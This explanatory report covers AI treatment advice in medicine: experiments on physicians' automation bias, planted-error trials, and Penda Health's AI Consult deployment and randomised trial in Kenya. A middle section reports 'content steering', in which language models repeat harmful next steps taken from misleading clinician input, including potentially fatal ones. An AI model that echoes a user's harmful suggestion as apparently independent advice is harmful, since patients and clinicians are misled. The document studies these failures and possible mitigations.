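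Experiments with chest X-rays, which test diagnosis rather than treatment, have had mixed results. In one, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it carried an AI label, although human experts had written all of it. Physicians with less expertise in reading X-rays did not show this bias. In another, which Nagendran and colleagues cite, experts were more confident when the advice carried an AI label, but no more accurate.

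Differences between the participants may explain part of the conflict. A radiologist reading an X-ray is doing the work they trained for and may resent or doubt a machine's opinion, whereas an internist who asks for a consultation has already decided they need help. Physicians have also become much more used to AI since the first X-ray experiment in 2021. And a label may change how physicians rate advice without changing what they do, just as intensive care doctors' attitudes to AI had little bearing on the doses they prescribed.

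Physicians should follow an AI's advice as often as specialists' advice only if the two are equally reliable. If the AI makes more mistakes than specialists on a certain kind of question, physicians should be more cautious about its advice on those questions.

### Adding to a plan or replacing a choice

Advice significantly improved physicians' scores in the language-model experiments but not in the 2026 sepsis experiment. One reason is that the advice differed in quality. Google's AI wrote better plans than the primary care physicians, at least by the study's standard, so physicians could improve by copying it. The sepsis model did worse than unaided physicians on the six complex cases, so physicians could benefit only by following its advice selectively or by reconsidering their own decisions.

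The tasks also differed in whether physicians could accept a suggestion and keep their own plan. A physician writing a full plan can add a blood test suggested by the AI without removing anything. In the sepsis experiment, physicians had to choose one treatment from the grid, so accepting a different one from the AI meant giving up their own.

This may limit how far the results on format apply to language models. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing one clear recommendation first and letting physicians open further options. That seems sensible for a drug dose, but a single recommendation could leave out most of what matters for a patient with several illnesses, while a full page may lead physicians to skip items. Researchers could test a compromise by giving physicians the same AI plan either as a full page or with its most important action at the top, and recording which items they adopt.

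## How do errors pass between model and physician?

A physician who reviews an AI plan is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, and many people hope that the model will also catch the physician's. Each check works only if the two opinions are independent. A physician who reads a wrong recommendation may adopt it, and a model given a physician's wrong idea may repeat it. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, although one has only copied the other's error.

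### What copying does to a second opinion

Suppose two reviewers check treatment plans and each misses 10% of the errors. If they work independently, they both miss 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of the errors. If the second instead copies the first reviewer's judgement half the time, the second misses (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.10), or 55%, of the errors the first missed. Both then miss 0.10 × 0.55, or 5.5%, of all errors. The second reviewer therefore catches only 45% of the errors the first missed, compared with 90% when working independently.

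Copying also makes agreement more common. Suppose the reviewers decide whether each dose is safe, and each is right 90% of the time. If they work independently, they agree on 82% of doses, and about 1% of those verdicts are wrong. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time, they agree on 91% of doses, and 6% of those verdicts are wrong. A clinic that tracked only the agreement rate would think its checks had improved.

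Studies of working clinics often can't show how much clinicians copied from the AI. In 102,059 virtual primary care visits, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* notes that these clinicians could see the list, so the figure measures agreement with the AI rather than accuracy. Doctronic's 99.2% agreement on treatment plans has the same weakness.

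### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should lead one to reject it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It causes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

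Errors of commission can lead directly to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unneeded rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Clinic records are a poor way to measure automation bias, because nobody knows for certain which advice was wrong. Researchers therefore plant wrong advice in test cases and compare the results with those of a control group. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025) describes a registered trial of diagnosis in which one group gets advice with deliberate errors in some cases and the other gets advice without them. A larger gap between the groups' scores indicates a stronger bias.

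However, that gap combines any harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice that only the control group sees. Physicians who ignored every planted error would still score lower than colleagues helped by correct advice. To separate the two effects, researchers need a third group without advice, or each physician's answer before seeing the advice.

In the 2021 pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners chose a diagnosis and a management plan for skin lesions, then saw fictitious AI advice and could change both. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct management plans fell by 29 percentage points, while the physicians' confidence rose by 5.7 points. A clinic therefore can't rely on physicians' reported doubts to identify these cases.

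### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Physicians handled wrong treatment advice much better when it was extreme. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. The suite had a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

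Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and set hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor. The physician then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the doses. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, and each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

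The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or about 63 of 76. Including cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion raises the figure to 92%, which leaves about six unsafe recommendations that would have reached the patient without a further check. The study's abstract counts the 92% as rejections, which assumes that the senior colleague would have said no, but senior physicians in the study stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations themselves.

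The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, or about 44 of 152. Roughly two in five of the recommendations they stopped were safe. They may have stopped some of the unsafe ones because of a general reluctance to let a machine give drugs, which would also deny patients the benefit of good advice.

Physicians could reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician's dose moved towards the AI's, as a share of the original gap between the two. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which is some protection if a colleague is available. Junior physicians asked for one more often than senior physicians (70% versus 28%).

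In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Two people are too few to estimate how often this would happen, but a colleague who trusts the AI can evidently help its error reach the patient.

The 83% stopping rate is probably higher than it would be on a real ward. The researchers deliberately chose extreme doses and acknowledge that this could inflate it. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so the physicians had good reason to stay alert. They were also under no time pressure, had already set their own doses, and had to answer a direct question about stopping the AI. Smaller errors in a busy unit would be harder to catch. Physicians may still make good use of poor advice, as those in the 2026 sepsis experiment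 did when they chose a plan one step away from it.

### Where the physicians looked

Developers often add explanations, hoping that a physician will read the AI's reasons and spot any flaw. The Imperial team tested this with glasses that recorded where physicians looked, and got usable data from 19 of the 38 participants. The screen showed four explanations, including the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted change in the risk of death.

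*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports that physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect.

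The physicians did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice. They seem to have compared the dose with what they already knew instead of investigating why the AI had recommended it. This works when a dose is obviously wrong, but would be less useful when the physician has to recheck a blood result to find the mistake.

Physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their rating of each type of explanation was unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Physicians' opinions of explanations also predicted their behaviour poorly in the team's earlier vignette experiment.

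### A wrong label that patients' outcomes contradicted

Some errors become visible only across many patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice such an error. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments about an invented disease and drug. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

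The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | Patients treated | Effectiveness rating | Correct rating |
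|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the label led physicians to withhold a useful drug from some patients. The average physician gave it to about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. Because the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five fewer patients would have recovered.

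Following the label also left physicians with little evidence against it. To see whether a drug works, a physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated. In the second, the average physician treated about 23 such patients and saw about 16 recover, which could easily make the drug seem effective. The physician had only six or seven untreated patients from whom to learn that people recovered just as often without the drug.

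Physicians who trusted AI more were not significantly more influenced by the label. The experiments don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular, because no group saw the same labels from a human expert or without a named source. The physicians knew nothing else about the patients, so following the label at first was reasonable. Vinas and colleagues accept that this could be sensible deference rather than bias, but they argue that the recoveries should at least have changed the final ratings.

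The results are compatible with those from intensive care. The Imperial physicians could recognise a dangerous dose from their training, but these physicians had no training that could help them recognise a wrong label for an invented disease. A hospital therefore shouldn't count on its physicians to notice that a model systematically undertreats one group of patients. Someone has to compare outcomes across the whole group, including patients who did not get the treatment.

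### Training, experience and warnings

Training in AI does not remove the problem, though the evidence comes from diagnosis rather than treatment. A 2026 *NEJM AI* trial tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

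The physicians offered flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss in those cases may have been about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

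The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap between the groups comes from correct advice helping the control group. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the bias, but it does show that such a course is not enough to make physicians safe reviewers.

Clinical experience seems to help physicians resist wrong AI suggestions, though again the evidence is about diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong, while very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

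Other studies have found less harm. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that experienced primary care physicians maintained their accuracy when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, whereas medical students deferred to it more. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's, but they can't have had many chances to do so. The physician had to be right and the AI wrong, and GPT-5 alone listed the right diagnosis among its top three in 77.1% of the trial's cases, compared with 37.2% for unaided clinicians.

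Warnings may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three models from other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

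The traffic light probably works better on planted errors than on real ones, because the researchers inserted errors that other models had a good chance of spotting. If all the models had learned the same outdated recommendation, the light would be green, and physicians might question the advice even less. Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, as clinicians in Kenya did with some of a note checker's alerts.

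### Content steering

Physicians also influence models. They often tell a model what they suspect and plan to do before asking for its opinion. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) call it content steering when the model then takes up diagnoses or actions from the clinician that it would not have proposed alone.

In content steering, a physician's own idea comes back in what looks like an independent plan. A physician who proposes a CT scan and then finds one in the model's list may take this as independent support for the scan. This differs from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user, because a physician can see open agreement and discount it.

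Lopez and colleagues used 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These are diagnostic puzzles, so the "next steps" are mainly tests and consultations, not drugs. They tested 21 variants of eight models, many of which differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each variant answered each case 20 times under each of three conditions:

- **No clinician input.** The model saw only the case.
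- **Expert input.** The model also saw a list of possible diagnoses that included the right one, and the next steps that experts had taken.
- **Misleading input.** The researchers removed the right diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced physician might plausibly suggest.

The models were instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician, but expert input still raised the share of answers with at least three of the clinician's next steps from 20.3% to 53.8%. The 20.3% is the agreement that arises without any influence, so the increase measures steering. Steering varied greatly between models, as the average share of the clinician's steps that a model included rose by 7 percentage points for one version of Gemini 3 Pro and by 53 for GPT-4o.

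Models often give better answers when they use an expert's ideas. After expert input, they included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, although some may have copied it from the expert's list. After misleading input, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, with the largest fall, 29.8 points, in GPT-4o.

### Repeating a harmful suggestion

The misleading input contained 246 next steps that physicians had rated as potentially harmful, on a scale from mild harm to death. Lopez and colleagues counted how many of these steps appeared in a model's answers, averaged across the 21 variants:

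| Potential harm | Steps in at least one of 20 answers | Steps in more than half of the 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The models repeated the most dangerous steps less often, but still repeated many of them. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once.

The last column shows the effect of a majority filter, which runs the same question through the model many times and keeps only the steps that appear in more than half of the answers. The filter removed 58% to 84% of the repeated harmful steps, depending on their severity. For ten of the 21 variants, it removed all the repeated steps that were potentially fatal. But when the researchers applied it to the answers that followed expert input, it also discarded 20.5% of the helpful steps and kept 73.1%.

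These figures probably overstate both the danger of asking a model once and the benefit of the filter. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers. A physician who asks once would therefore see fewer harmful steps than the middle column suggests.

Some of the harmful steps in the table came from the model rather than the clinician. Misleading input raised the share of harmful steps in Gemini 3 Pro's answers by at most half a percentage point. Its high-reasoning version still proposed 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but it would presumably have proposed most of these occasionally without the misleading input.

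### Telling the model that the physician may be wrong

An easier remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tested this on three models by adding a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input. They also tried telling the models that the user was inexperienced, and combining the two messages.

With these messages, the share of mildly harmful steps that appeared in more than half of the answers fell on average from 23.2% to 2.8%, and the share for severely harmful steps fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. The messages were least effective against potentially fatal steps. The share of these that appeared at least once fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%, and one of the messages made GPT-5 repeat more of them.

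Physicians who are confidently wrong won't say that they are unsure. But the statement of uncertainty did not reduce the benefit of expert input, so software could add it to every query without asking whether the physician is unsure. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so whether this would work with newer ones is unknown.

Making a model harder to sway is a less attractive solution. A model that never changes its answer can't pass on the physician's errors, but it also can't use new information from the physician, such as a drug the patient stopped last week. Lopez and colleagues also had a clinician argue with models about the diagnosis. As they increased GPT-5's reasoning, the share of correct diagnoses it kept despite a wrong argument rose from 54.3% to 93.8%, but the share of wrong diagnoses it corrected after a good argument fell from 86.4% to 26.3%.

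### Keeping the first judgements apart

The surest way to stop errors passing between physician and model is to have each reach a first judgement separately. The software gives the model the patient's details without the physician's diagnosis or plan, and keeps the model's answer hidden until the physician has recorded a plan. Any agreement between them is then better evidence that the plan is right, because neither could have copied the other. After seeing the model's answer, the physician can revise the plan, as in the Google study of the librarian with suspected hypothyroidism.

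Lopez and colleagues recommend part of this procedure for models that conform easily, advising clinicians to get the model's opinion before entering their own. This keeps the physician's opinion from influencing the model's, but physicians who read the model's answer straight away are exposed to automation bias. If the physician goes first instead, the physician's plan can influence the model's answer if the software passes it on. Preventing both problems therefore depends less on who works first than on when the physician and the model each receive the other's answer.

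Withholding the physician's opinion from a model keeps its analysis more independent than instructing it to ignore that opinion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers. When those answers were already in the conversation, the analysis that was meant to be independent included all of the physician's next steps in 52% of sampled cases, compared with 24% when the model had not seen them. The sample covered only 58 encounters with two vignettes, but the larger study by Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern.

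A physician and a model can judge a case separately and still make the same mistake, because both may rely on an error that someone else wrote in the chart. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) describes a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. The 20 models they tested accepted errors in discharge notes more often than errors in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Even if today's plan is hidden from the model, the model may still see an incorrect plan in an earlier note. The 1% figure in the calculation with two reviewers applies only if they have no such source of error in common.

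### AI first or physician first?

Everett and colleagues' trial compared the two orders directly, though for diagnosis rather than treatment. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six vignettes. The AI-first group could read the model's analysis before giving their own. The AI-second group answered without AI, gave the model their answers along with the case, and could then revise those answers.

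Physicians scored an average of 85% in the AI-first group and 82% in the AI-second group, a difference that was not significant. The AI-second group had scored 75% before consulting the model. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This is only limited evidence against asking physicians to commit themselves first, because the trial had no planted errors. The model scored 87% on its own, so any arrangement that drew physicians closer to its answers would tend to raise their scores. An independent first opinion should help mainly when the model is wrong. The AI-second group may also have received less useful advice, because the model had already seen their answers and often repeated them. The trial did not test keeping both judgements hidden until both were complete.

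Other evidence favours some kind of independent assessment. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the work to the other.

Physicians in Everett and colleagues' AI-second group took longer per case than those in the AI-first group, averaging 688 seconds against 631, though the difference could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six AI-second participants who had not followed the instructions, that group's average rose to 723 seconds, and the difference became statistically significant. For a physician who sees 20 patients a day, an extra 92 seconds per patient would add up to about half an hour.

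That is probably too much for every routine visit, and physicians under pressure might type a token plan just to see the AI's. Before showing the advice, a clinic could, for example, ask physicians to record only whether they would start, stop or change a high-risk drug. This would take seconds and protect the decisions where a copied error could do the most harm, but the AI could still influence the rest of the plan.

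## What has happened when such systems were used in clinics?

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI advice in tens of thousands of real visits. Its system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check notes. Its users are clinical officers, not physicians. They study for three years, complete an internship, and then diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda's results are therefore indirect evidence about physicians, who might catch more of a model's mistakes but also gain less from its advice.

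### The first version and its audit

The first version, introduced by Penda in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly chosen cases, scoring the AI's feedback from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 cases scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3, while one note contained too little to assess. The team found no unsafe advice.

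A larger review of the same version was less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians examined 1,469 visits from mid-2024. They judged that 99% of the AI's responses agreed with local guidelines, but that 7.8% contained a potentially harmful recommendation. By that standard, the audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding no harmful advice in 99 cases, so the physicians were probably stricter than the auditors. They had major safety concerns about only 2.5% of responses, and an audit of 99 cases would have about an 8% chance of finding no such responses.

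Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of visits, although they had asked for the advice. Harmful advice seemed to influence them more than good advice. It appeared in the final note in 58% of cases where the AI gave it, while only about 22% of the notes that began with a safety problem improved. However, when the researchers rechecked the major concerns, most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing in such a case could count as having followed harmful advice, so the comparison probably exaggerates the AI's influence.

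### Green, yellow and red

Since January 2025, AI Consult has run automatically. Each time the clinician fills in a field, such as the diagnosis or the drugs, and moves on, the software sends the note so far to GPT-4o without the patient's identity. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red box marks a serious concern, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can leave the plan unchanged.

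Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with a recommendation to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and prescribed drugs. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. She finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

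If too many alerts are unimportant, clinicians start to dismiss all of them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda set the thresholds by giving the model examples of what should get each colour. A note without vital signs gets a red alert. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but avoiding them would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians usually write, so Penda relaxed the rule. It also had to stop alerts about missing blood pressure readings in children, because its clinics don't routinely take those readings, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

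The timing of alerts mattered too. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The colours were informative, since physicians who later rated the notes found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. By their ratings, a clinician who took a green tick as approval of the treatment would be wrong about a third of the time.

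### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in shadow mode, logging alerts without showing them. Penda could then measure how often clinicians corrected a problem without seeing an alert.

Its main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. In the first weeks, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Without shadow mode, Penda might have credited the tool with fixes that clinicians were making anyway.

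Penda's reviewers found the red alerts generally sound, so they looked for other reasons clinicians were ignoring them. The software was slow when many clinicians used it at once, and advice arrived late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs. Others didn't realise that red alerts were important.

Penda made the software faster, and from March its managers worked to increase uptake. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others and discussed cases where an alert had improved care. Each clinician also received their own left-in-red rate and a ranking against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. Coaching can't account for the whole drop, because the software had also improved. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts did not sustain their improvement.

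A young adult in the shadow group died after a visit for chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The system logged several red alerts during the visit, but they were hidden from the clinician. An infant in the other group died after the system issued red alerts recommending oxygen, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers considered both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the advice.

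### Fewer errors in the notes

To measure the effect on care, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rate a random sample of 5,666 notes without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The study reports 39,849 visits in all, although its two groups add up to 39,579. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors of every kind:

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
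|---|---|
| Taking the history | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choosing tests | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

The study's figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and could have been due to chance.

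The raters often disagreed about whether a treatment was an error (κ = 0.22). Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups, so it doesn't explain the result. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes, which often omit care the patient received. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the shadow group. Some of the apparent improvement, such as fewer visits without patient education, may therefore reflect better recording of the same care.

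The estimated benefit was larger when language models rated the notes than when physicians did. With GPT-4.1 as the rater, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. The clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria, and another OpenAI model then rated them. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

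Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those treated by clinicians with AI Consult, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it (p = 0.234). Only about 38% of patients answered, so this comparison is weak evidence for or against a benefit.

### The randomised trial

A more reliable test of patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. The researchers added no incentives to follow the advice because they wanted to see how the tool performed in routine care.

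The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure without knowing each patient's group.

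Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, so the unadjusted odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (an odds ratio of 0.77), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13), since the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08.

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and with only about six clinicians per clinic, chance can leave a clinic with mostly one kind. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example shows what this can do if failure is more common in some clinics than in others:

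| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Patients do better with AI in both clinics, but the AI group has a higher overall failure rate because more of its patients attended the clinic where failure is common. This is Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic gives the fairer estimate here because it compares patients within the same clinic.

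The adjusted result is still not evidence of a benefit. Michigan Public describes it as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but they are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

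The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of failures from 2% to 1%. The groups may also have differed less than intended. Clinicians who had used the tool earlier in the year had learned to avoid triggering some red alerts, and any in the control group may have kept those habits.

### How clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases, mostly so in 42.4%, at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

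The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6% of the 1,000 cases, which included decisions to follow the advice as well as decisions to reject it. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions they had followed at least some of it. Even if the panel had objected to every complete rejection and every case of full adherence, 289 of the unjustified decisions would have involved partial adherence.

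Since the advice was usually sound, clinicians who made unjustified decisions had probably usually followed part of it and left out something the panel considered necessary. This is similar to how intensive care clinicians responded to sepsis advice, and it suggests that following only part of the advice can lose much of its value. But clinicians may have had good reasons that the notes didn't record, such as a drug being out of stock or a patient refusing a test, so the 71.6% is an uncertain measure of how often they were wrong.

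### Why better-rated plans may not improve outcomes

The panel also rated 2,000 of the trial's notes. Clinicians with AI Consult had 1.71 times the odds of a better rating for their treatment plan (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.34). Better treatment plans could still leave the rate of treatment failure almost unchanged.

Many patients in primary care have illnesses that get better on their own, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A viral cold usually clears up with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. Raters in the 2025 study found treatment errors in about half of visits even with AI Consult, but treatment failed in only about 2% of the trial's patients. If those rates held for the same patients, at least 95% of the flawed plans would not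 have led to failure within two weeks. Some of the errors may do harm too late for a 14-day trial to detect. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, can damage the heart over many years.

Rare failures also make a modest benefit very hard to measure. Suppose treatment errors cause half of all failures and the tool prevents 13% of those errors. The failure rate would then fall from 2% to 1.87%, or about 1.3 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. A study would need roughly 175,000 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more to allow for differences between clinicians. Hospitalisations and deaths are rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the trial's AI group and 17 in its control group. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

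The ratings may also overstate how much treatment improved. The panel didn't know which clinicians had used AI Consult, but it judged the plans from notes that the tool had helped to improve, and clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into those notes. Measures based on actual prescribing showed no clear benefit. Among patients with a fever, clinicians made the right decision about whether to prescribe antibiotics for 42% of the AI group and 46% of the control group. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to start treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. These groups were small, so the study could have missed a real improvement, but the results don't support the large gain seen in the ratings.

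Outcome measures are also biased. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients given inappropriate drugs sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients may have felt that a prescription, even an unnecessary one, met their needs. If patients who don't get an unnecessary drug are also more likely to return with the same symptoms, counting return visits as treatment failures could make good prescribing look worse.

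A clinic might still reasonably keep the tool. In the trial, GPT-4o cost about four cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool after adjustment. The typical consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, whereas in the 2025 study clinicians with the tool took about three minutes longer.

### An American clinic and AI plans that nobody saw

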